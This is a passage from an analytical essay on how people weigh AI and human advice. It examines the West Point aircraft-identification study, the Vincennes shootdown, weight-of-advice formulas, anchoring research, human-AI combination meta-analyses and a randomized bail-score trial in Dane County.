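The adjusted rates in the last row are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they have a different denominator. The raw rates are percentages of all the rounds in the table, including the half or so in which the advice was correct and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted rates come from a regression on the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong. The regression also controls for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The adjusted rates are more useful for a commander who wants to know what happens when the system makes a mistake.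 They are 8.3 per cent for the cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

These rates may understate the difference between cadets and the public. Wrong advice contradicts a participant only if their first answer was right, and during practice cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave way about 11 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted them, and the public about 35 per cent.

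### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of its advice, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology, including AI. The cadets scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background, and they were also more sceptical of AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public.

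But West Point selects its cadets rather than taking people at random, and 72 per cent of those surveyed were men, against 43 per cent of the public sample. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet available. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a plane does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the three years between the surveys.

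The regression by Kahn and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that AI education caused the difference between cadets and the public. If knowing about AI protected people from wrong advice, participants with more AI background should have followed such advice less often. Kahn and colleagues found no such relationship, and the difference between the groups remained after they adjusted for background. A regression of this form could miss a rise and fall like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported, so it does not rule out a role for knowledge. Other features of West Point, such as selection, discipline or general military training, could also explain the difference.

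A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. Someone who can see that a plane has enemy wing tips has a reason to ignore an adviser who calls it friendly, regardless of how much they know about AI. By contrast, the average and spread of the public's practice scores were close to what coin-tossing would produce. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably accounts for only part of the difference in skill.

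Some members of the public may not have been trying. A participant who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and then change it half the time. He would appear to follow wrong advice in 25 per cent of the rounds where it was wrong, which is more than the public's 18.2 per cent. The cadets may have paid closer attention because their course director had invited them and offered a small amount of course credit. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so those rounds do not show how often people change their answers for no reason.

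The cadets' lower error rate is therefore good evidence that they resisted wrong advice better than the comparison group on this task, but weak evidence that training caused the difference.

### What counts as rejecting correct advice

For the other result, Kahn and colleagues counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. The cadets' count must include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, and 229 of these were counted as rejections. A person can reject a correct answer only if their own first answer was wrong. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in at least 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, after getting 77 per cent right during practice.

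This also undermines Kahn and colleagues' comparison between the two kinds of error. If every unchanged answer after correct advice counts as a rejection, almost any group that rarely changes its answers will seem to reject correct advice more often than it accepts wrong advice.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of whether the AI's advice helped. If exactly half of the advice was correct, members of the public switched to the right answer about 78 times and to the wrong one about 143 times, so the advice made their decisions worse. The cadets switched to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one about 20 times. Because the split between correct and incorrect advice was only roughly even, that difference is too small to show whether the advice helped them.

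A cadet who starts with the wrong answer and keeps it after correct advice may distrust the AI, or she may just be sure that she saw a tapered wing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. To establish algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, they would have to show that cadets accepted the same correction more often from a human analyst. They do not report that comparison for correct advice alone.

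The overall switching rates suggest that the source made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, and the public in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The study's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 for the public, without explaining why.)

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost identical in the two conditions. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, and it is reasonable to give more weight to an adviser with more testing. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so cadets might respond just as readily to claims about testing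 in a contractor's sales presentation.

### The USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as a warning about rejecting correct machine output. The official inquiry supports part of their account, but not their statement that the Aegis system identified the plane as a civilian airliner. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to make that judgment, though Aegis did provide accurate data, including the plane's civilian transponder signal and its steady climb.

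On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator briefly picked up a transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal probably came from a military plane on the ground. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Aegis had also detected the civilian signal, but the officer coordinating air defence accepted the F-14 identification because Iranian military aircraft could send both. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked Flight 655, partly because the flight was late and the room was dark.

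As the plane came closer, another operator repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing, which his own console would have displayed. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision. He fired, and the missiles destroyed an airliner carrying some 290 people.

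Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an event rejects information that does not fit it. The crew had received warnings of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to the airfield. Scenario fulfillment explains their behaviour better than a dislike of machines does, because they believed a stray electronic signal that suggested an attack and then overlooked accurate electronic data that contradicted it. This resembles selective adherence more than algorithm aversion, although in the final minute the air-defence adviser did rely on human reports instead of an accurate display.

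It is uncertain how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because a plane at that height could still have attacked and this one had not answered the ship's warnings. He also wanted the equipment changed, because the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The US military was investigating its own ship, so its judgments of blame call for caution, but the evidence that the plane was climbing comes from the ship's recordings.

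Horowitz and Kahn give an example of the opposite failure. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

### Military personnel and decisions to strike

People may treat an AI differently when they think about killing than when they identify aircraft in a survey, where a mistake harms nobody. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested this with a replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. According to its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved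 strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

Because the experiments compared the AI with human officers, they provide better evidence of algorithm aversion than the West Point study does. They may also help explain why the cadets treated the two advisers alike. A cadet could look at the plane, while someone deciding on a strike depends on information others gathered. If the AI gives no details, the decision-maker has little to check. But the difference in approval rates does not show which group judged the strikes better.

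Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the experiment but warns against drawing too much from one study. Wartime conditions may differ. A passage from the study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. The dispute matters because an officer who hesitates over one AI recommendation in an experiment might still approve hundreds under pressure to keep up.

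Higher-ranking officers also report conditional trust in AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The military draws many of its future generals and admirals from these colleges. Each officer rated a series of hypothetical AI technologies in a war against a major adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technologies, including precision, autonomy, the number of civilians they killed and the rules that governed them.

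On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and the highest level of deaths reduced average trust to 0.47. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust showed no clear difference based on whether American allies or adversaries used the same technology.

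Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers distinguish between systems when asked about them. But the officers received no advice and made no decisions, and people do not always act on the caution they express, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation showed. Much of the variation in trust is also unrelated to machines, since an officer would presumably object to a human plan that killed a thousand civilians. One respondent expressed something closer to algorithm aversion when he wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but the survey included no question about whether he would fully trust an equally good human adviser.

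## Numerical advice to forecasters and the pull of anchors

The cadets who identified aircraft could only keep an answer or change it. An official who estimates a quantity, such as next year's asylum claims or the chance of a coup, can also move part of the way towards an adviser's figure. The weight of advice measures that move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

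Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry puts the chance that a ceasefire will collapse at 30 per cent. After seeing a forecasting model's estimate of 70 per cent, she revises hers to 42. She has moved 12 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

The measure can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model had given 31 per cent and she had moved from 30 to 35, her weight would be 5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, follow the usual practice of resetting weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. An average weight can also be far from most people's individual weights. In one of their groups the average was 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so many people must have barely moved while others went most of the way to the advice.

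### How far an official should move

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the analyst and the model are. For a probability, "error" here means the distance from the figure that all the available evidence would support. Assume that neither of them leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing how far off she is gives no clue to how far off the model is. If she gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of her final estimate is

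(1 − w)² σ₁² + w² σ₂²

where σ₁ is her typical error (the square root of her average squared error) and σ₂ is the model's. The sum is smallest when (1 − w) σ₁² = w σ₂², which gives the best weight:

w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If her typical error is 20 points and the model's is 10, the best weight on the model's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. Here is the typical error of her final estimate at several weights, both in this case and in the opposite one.

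| Weight of advice | Analyst's error 20, model's 10 | Analyst's error 10, model's 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the model) | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 1 (adopts the model's figure) | 10.0 | 20.0 |

If she gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.8, she does slightly better than the model alone, even though her own estimates are much worse, because some of her errors cancel some of the model's. At 0.3 she is off by about 14 points and would do better to copy the model. A weight of 0.3 would be about right if the model's typical error were one and a half times her own.

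Errors are rarely independent in practice. The analyst and the model may both depend on the same news reports, and if the reports are wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight becomes

w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When she is less accurate than the model, shared errors are a reason to follow the model more closely. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises the best weight on the model to about 0.88, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1, so her own estimate adds nothing. Above 0.5, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which means going past the model's figure, but nobody is likely to know the correlation well enough to try that. If she and the model are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises.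 If two estimates are each typically off by 20 points, their average is typically off by about 14 points when their errors are independent and about 17 when the correlation is 0.5.

People tend to adjust their estimates too little when they get advice. According to Logg and her co-authors, someone advised by one randomly chosen person should usually give the advice a weight of 0.5, but people on average move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards it. This adds little error when the adviser is equally good. If both have a typical error of 20 points, a weight of 0.3 leaves an error of 15.2 points instead of 14.1. The added error is large when the adviser is much better than the person taking the advice.

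### National-security professionals and an algorithm's forecasts

Logg and her co-authors tested whether people give less weight to a number when it comes from a machine. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them a figure of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. People told that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' guesses gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those told that it was those participants' average gave it 0.30. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). A group of 119 academic researchers, asked to predict the last result, expected people to favour the human advice.

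People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, while the algorithm combined the guesses of 314 people. If all these people are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, the formula gives a best weight of 0.5 for the single person and almost exactly 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they under-relied on both, and by a wider margin on the algorithm.

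The experiment closest to government work compared 301 online workers with 70 American national-security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Besides the photograph, both groups had to forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these forecasts came from a forecasting tournament, but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm.

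The online workers gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labeled algorithmic. Logg and colleagues conclude that professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice.

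Good evidence shows that professionals discounted the advice. They discounted the human forecasters' advice too, so this was not algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. The professionals' accuracy gives no sign that they forecast much better than the adviser, which would have made the discounting sensible.

It is much less certain how much accuracy the professionals lost by resisting the advice, because the comparison uses only three events. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but it scored 1.55 on the cyber sanctions, because it put their chance at 12 per cent and a government imposed them on 29 December 2016. The advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, so anyone who had answered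 50 per cent every time would have beaten it. If the sanctions had come a week later, the average would have been 0.18. The study would need more questions, rather than more professionals, to reduce this element of luck.

### After the algorithm makes a mistake

None of these participants had seen the algorithm fail. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), the usual citation for algorithm aversion, people chose between an algorithm's estimates and a human's (their own or another participant's). As Logg and colleagues recount it, people who had watched the algorithm make errors became less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than the human, and they were more forgiving of human errors. But people who had seen no errors chose the algorithm at least as often as the human, so the two sets of experiments agree about people who have not seen the algorithm fail. The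 2015 work did not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though later writers have often cited it as proof that they do.

Some apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues adapted the 2015 task and let people choose, before making any estimate, whose answer would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's answer, and 66 per cent chose it over their own. An official who overrules a model may trust it at least as much as she trusts a colleague, but trust her own judgement more.

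The reaction that Dietvorst and his co-authors found is especially likely with forecasting models. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives events a 70 per cent chance will seem wrong about three times in ten, and an official who remembers those three may stop listening to it. The computer aid in Skitka's flight task, by contrast, was right so often that students stopped checking it. This may partly explain why people tend to rely too much on alarms and monitoring systems and too little on forecasts, though no experiment covered here compared the two directly. Many official forecasts also take years to resolve, so an analyst might rarely learn whether the model was right.

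Research on people's general preferences does not settle how an official would react. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm across a range of settings, and that many move towards the algorithm once they learn something about it. A meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people who had to act on advice preferred it from a human, but less so when the decision had little personal relevance. That could reconcile it with Logg's results, since a stranger's weight in a photograph has little personal relevance to most people. The finding is harder to apply to officials, because their decisions matter a great deal but mostly affect other people.

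### Seeing the model's figure first

Logg and colleagues measured weight of advice only in people who had already committed to a first estimate. Suppose instead that the analyst, who would have said 30 per cent by herself, sees the model's estimate of 70 per cent first and reports 46. The head of her unit treats her figure as a second opinion and averages it with the model's, which gives 58. Using her unaided estimate would have given 50. The head meant to give the model half the weight but has given it 70 per cent, because the model had already influenced the analyst's figure.

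Her estimate is no longer independent, because it contains two fifths of any error in the model's figure. Consulting four more analysts who had also seen the 70 would not help, since each estimate would contain part of the same error and averaging cannot remove it. Their agreement would also look like confirmation. If all five would have said about 30 on their own and the model's figure shifted them to 46, the head of the unit would never find out that their unaided views differed from the model's by 40 points.

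Anchoring on a good model can make an official's estimates more accurate while also making her useless as a check on the model. If her typical error is 20 points and the model's is 10, moving two fifths of the way toward the model's estimate reduces her error to about 13.

Researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice unless participants give a first estimate, so they have to compare people who saw different numbers, or change the conditions under which people see the same one. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how much time people had. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a course from ten facts, such as absences and past failures, and told them that an AI model was 85 per cent accurate. In 36 test cases, participants saw the model's prediction together with the facts, before giving any answer. The researchers had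 reversed a correct prediction in eight of those cases.

Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67 per cent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring that weakens with time, because moving away from a number takes effort. The evidence is thin, since each percentage comes from 94 judgments and the confidence interval for the trend barely excludes zero. The study also had no group that did the task without AI. People who have to read ten facts will probably do better with 25 seconds than with 10 even without AI, so the improvement might come from better reading rather than a weaker anchor.

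Since time is limited, Rastogi and colleagues then tried giving people 25 seconds for cases in which the model had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. When participants knew about the model's confidence, this allocation helped them reject wrong low-confidence predictions. Overall accuracy, however, was about the same as when the researchers divided the time equally or at random.

People with more time may catch more wrong advice but also reject more of the right advice, like the benefits officer who grew suspicious after a warning about automation bias. Extra time is worthwhile mainly when the official has information that the model lacks.

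### Dice and prison sentences

An official can anchor on a number without any machine being involved. The most famous demonstration comes from Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. They used numbers that carried no information at all, for which the best weight is zero, so any movement towards them was a mistake. (Moving towards a model's forecast may be perfectly reasonable.)

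*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, along with a clear statement that the number was random. Those who read the higher number gave longer sentences. In another experiment, participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded so that the result was always three or nine. Although 79 per cent of participants called the number irrelevant to their decision, those with the higher number again gave longer sentences.

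In Daniel Kahneman's retelling of the dice experiment, which the website Quotosaurus reproduces, the average sentence was eight months after a nine and five months after a three. The sentences differed by half as much as the numbers did. Kahneman says the people who threw the dice were judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, but Englich says they were junior lawyers. She reports that, across the wider series of studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

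The replication record is a reason for caution about the dice result. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of attempts to repeat published findings, lists no direct replication of the study, though it includes 24 others from the same journal, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The explanation for the result has also lost support. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack argued that a high number brings incriminating arguments to mind more easily, an idea known as selective accessibility. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce one of the theory's main supporting findings. Two large preregistered attempts also failed to replicate *Subliminal anchoring*, in which two of the original three researchers reported an effect from numbers that people did not consciously notice.

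The evidence for anchoring in general is much stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found a large average effect, 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. It found smaller effects, or none, when the anchors were random numbers and when people had incentives to be accurate. The dice experiment is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a judge would respond to a number she knows is meaningless.

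The legal evidence is better for numbers that have some bearing on the case. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies that included a group with no anchor, the effect was 0.58 standard deviations. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, and some preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the number change its influence. A plaintiff's demand may be evidence of how badly he was hurt, so a court that moves towards it is not necessarily making a mistake. But the researchers cite work in which a higher demand raised the damages without changing how serious people thought the injury was, which looks more like anchoring than a response to evidence.

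If a ministry switched off its forecasting model, its analysts would therefore still anchor on last year's figure, or on whatever the most senior person said first.

### When people with AI beat both

Weights and anchors matter to a government because they affect accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

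The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy and the interface the same across several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

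The meta-analysis suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For numerical estimates, the table of weights offers an explanation that doesn't require this skill. Suppose a forecaster always gives the model's advice a weight of 0.3. When she is the better forecaster, using the advice gives her an error of 9.2 points, which is lower than both her own error without it (10) and the model's (20). When the model is better, the advice reduces her error from 20 to 14.3, but the model's error is still lower, at 10. The meta-analysis found the same pattern, and moving too little toward the advice would produce it.

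A fixed habit cannot explain the result for the bird pictures, though. Someone who adopts the AI's answer on a random 30 per cent of pictures will score between 73 and 81 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, people must have followed the AI mainly where they were wrong and it was right, as Vaccaro and colleagues suppose. Most of the results they pooled came from choices of this sort, so their explanation probably accounts for more of the gains than the arithmetic of weights does.

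The type of work also mattered. Combinations fell short by 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between set options. They came out ahead by 0.19 in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, although that figure by itself could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human took the AI's input and made the final decision, which is also how most governments use such tools.

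Generative AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and code the newer experiments, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

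People and AI got better results when they split a task between them than when they did not. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest AI models are bound to be missing or scarce. If those models outperform people at more tasks, there will be more official decisions of the kind where human input has tended to lower accuracy.

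A ministry that wants to know whether its own analysts are in that group has to measure how accurately the analysts and the model each forecast alone. For the analysts, this means recording their estimates before they see the model's figure and comparing those estimates with what happened. If the analysts have always seen the figure before writing down their forecasts, the ministry has no such estimates to compare.

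## Judges given risk scores

At a bail hearing soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person may go home before trial and on what terms. Many judges now consider a risk score along with the police report and the lawyers' arguments. In one Wisconsin county, researchers supplied the score in a randomly chosen half of cases to compare decisions made with and without it. Most ministries have no such comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this trial and research from other courts, and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

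### What the score predicts, and who else advises

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date, and another for the risk of arrest for a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. It uses criminal record, current charge and age, but not race or sex. Like most tools that courts use, it relies on a simple points formula rather than modern machine learning.

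A locally written rule then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, which includes Madison, the main choice was between a *signature bond*, which lets people leave without paying anything, and *cash bail*, which requires them to deposit money first.

Such tools predict better than chance, but not by much. If only one of two released people goes on to miss court or commit a crime, a tool that guessed at random would rank that person as riskier half the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found that they did so between 64 and 73 per cent of the time.

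Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe how the score reached the judicial officer, called a commissioner in Dane County. County staff searched criminal records, calculated the scores and brought printed copies to a courtroom attached to the jail. The commissioner usually read the printout along with the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. He heard 20 to 40 cases in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each.

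The commissioner also heard advice from a prosecutor, who spoke about the charges, the incident and the person's record, and from a public defender, who spoke about the person's family, work and ties to the county. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one, so the score could have little effect in those cases. In some other courts, a pretrial officer also makes a recommendation.

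The human advice was not independent of the score. The commissioner often asked the lawyers why their recommendations differed from the printout, which they had usually received only minutes earlier. The trial therefore measured the effect of the score on everyone in the room.

### One commissioner and 1,891 cases

Only even-numbered cases came with the printout. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the main analysis of decision quality, uses 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

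The number of judges is much smaller. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, so the trial mostly measures how one man responded to the scores. He told Greiner and colleagues that he had become better at guessing what the score would have been in cases without a printout. If his guesses were good, the two groups differed less than intended, and the trial understates the score's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how assigning scored cases to judges differently could change the estimated effect.

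The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how far the recommendation moved decisions.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the commissioner did not see it | Cash bail when he saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Harsh recommendations made the judge harsher, and lenient ones made him more lenient. The two shifts almost cancel out in the bottom row, which is why Imai, Jiang and colleagues found little overall effect in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), their first analysis of the trial.

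The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76 per cent of cases when he saw it and 70 per cent when he did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly attribute the 70 per cent figure to judges who had the score. Even the correct figure, 76 per cent, is a poor measure of deference, because most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation.

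Anchoring would move decisions in both directions, and it would make bail types and amounts vary less when the printout was present, as Greiner and colleagues found. A sensible official who learned something from the score would behave the same way. To tell anchoring from learning, researchers need to know whether the changed decisions were better.

### Outcomes nobody can see

If the commissioner gives someone a signature bond and the police arrest that person again, the record shows that he was too lenient. If he imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes they can observe, so they cannot simply count how often a judge is right.

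Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem by measuring the difference between the two groups instead of the error rate in each. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows who the 750 are, or even that there are 750, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both groups. If the commissioner gives signature bonds to 520 of them without the score and 530 with it, he must have imposed needless cash bail on ten fewer people. In symbols,

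FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

where FP is the share of all cases that end in needless cash bail, TN is the share in which someone receives a signature bond and stays out of trouble, and the subscripts mean with the score (1) and without it (0). Researchers can observe both terms on the right. They can also observe mistakes of leniency directly, so they can calculate the total change in errors.

Imai and colleagues' table, which covers the same number of cases but uses slightly older data, shows how this works. Without the score, 494 of 943 people received a signature bond and were not arrested for a new crime, compared with 503 of 948 with the score. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share of people who received a signature bond and were then arrested for a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent, so the two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points.

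That improvement could easily be chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in accuracy. But a simple calculation from the same table gives a 95 per cent interval from 9 points fewer errors to 6 points more. If the score had changed only the 6 per cent of decisions by which agreement rose, and had corrected every one, errors would have fallen by about 6 points, and the analysis could still have missed it. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for case characteristics, which probably narrows the interval somewhat, and they call their estimates relatively precise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably powered. It had enough cases to rule out a very large change in bail decisions, but too few to show whether the score improved the decisions it changed.

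The method also assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision, but Greiner and colleagues describe another route, through supervision. When a case had a printout, the county's pretrial service ordinarily used the supervision level the printout recommended. Otherwise, staff used their own judgment. If closer supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the measured effect comes from supervision, not from the commissioner's accuracy.

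*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the full trial, confirms that the score changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent when he did not. Yet across all cases, 28 per cent of people had a new arrest with the score and 27 per cent without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

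Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, they estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about one person in twenty. If the score changed the decision for 6 per cent of people, and one in twenty of them behaved differently as a result, it changed the behaviour of about 3 people in every 1,000, some for the better and some for the worse, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

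The second reason explains why crime did not fall, but it cannot explain why decisions were no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge a decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have prevented any misconduct. So a good score could have made decisions more accurate even if bail deterred nobody.

Hanson had expected a better result, telling the researchers that the score was "the best tool I have" and that he would be astonished if it made no difference to outcomes. Like Hanson, an official can sincerely feel that advice helps when the records show no benefit.

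### Replacing the commissioner

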